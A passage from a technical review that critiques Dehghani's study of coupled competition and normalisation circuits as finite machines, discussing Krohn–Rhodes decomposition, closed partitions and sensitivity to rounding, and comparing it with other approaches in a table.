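| Each sets the other's input in turn | 32 | 8 | None |

Dehghani's main inference is that coupling two circuits can create computational structure that neither has alone. The main example is a system in which competition sets the input to normalisation. In this system, an input string of two symbols switches the inhibition on or off and moves normalisation between levels 0 and 1, while the same group of neurons remains the winner.

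By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, every finite machine has a decomposition of this kind, so having one does not make a brain special. The groups are more informative, because some machines need only flip-flops, as the last row of the table shows. But the requirement for a group is easy to meet, since one string of any length that swaps two states is enough.

The main example also depends less on the coupling between the two circuits than it appears to. The competition circuit makes the same change in inhibition, in response to the same two inputs, when it runs alone. In the coupled system, its updates still don't depend on the normalisation level, so grouping the 32 states by competition state gives a closed partition. The normalisation circuit then follows the cycle that the competition circuit produces. Dehghani is right that the cycle involves both circuits, but under a closed-partition test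 the system would count as a serial decomposition, with competition as the independent part.

The same reasoning explains why, in Dehghani's exhaustive search, all 65,536 ways of letting competition set the input to normalisation gave a machine with groups. The competition circuit runs by itself in all of them, so the combined machine must contain its groups. The search kept both circuits' transition tables fixed, so it does not show whether randomly filled tables of the same size would contain as many groups.

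Dehghani warns that the results depend on how the continuous circuits are made discrete, and the normalisation machine is a clear example. The model rounds halves to the nearest even number. At level 2, the formula gives exactly 0.5 for input 1, which rounds to 0, and 1.5 for input 3, which rounds to 2. If 0.5 rounds up to 1 instead, no string swaps two levels, and the machine's only group disappears. The cycle in the competition circuit also includes two points at which a group of neurons exactly reaches its threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would break the cycle.

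The calculation is exact, but only for models that Dehghani specified by hand. The study is therefore evidence about what coupled finite machines can do, but only indirect evidence about what brains or RNNs do.

### How the three approaches compare

The table includes the closed-partition test from the earlier sections for comparison:

| Approach | Exact or statistical | Where the factors come from | Trained network | Intervention on the internal state |
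|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Statistical | Known beforehand | Transformers, RNNs and LSTMs | None, only the inputs vary |
| Boyd and colleagues | Exact proofs, but statistical measures | Variables given, grouping discovered | None | None |
| Dehghani | Exact | Two circuits given, groups discovered | None | None |
| Closed-partition test | Exact | Discovered from the transition table | Only through an extracted automaton | None |

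The methods would be easier to combine on a simpler, deterministic task such as the two-counter machine, which has a natural finite automaton for the closed-partition test. The beliefs that Shai and colleagues studied take infinitely many values, so their networks have no such automaton. A researcher could train RNNs on the two-counter machine, follow the procedure from the previous section, and add the same measurements of dimension and overlap. A factored network would need at most three dimensions, with separate directions for i and j.
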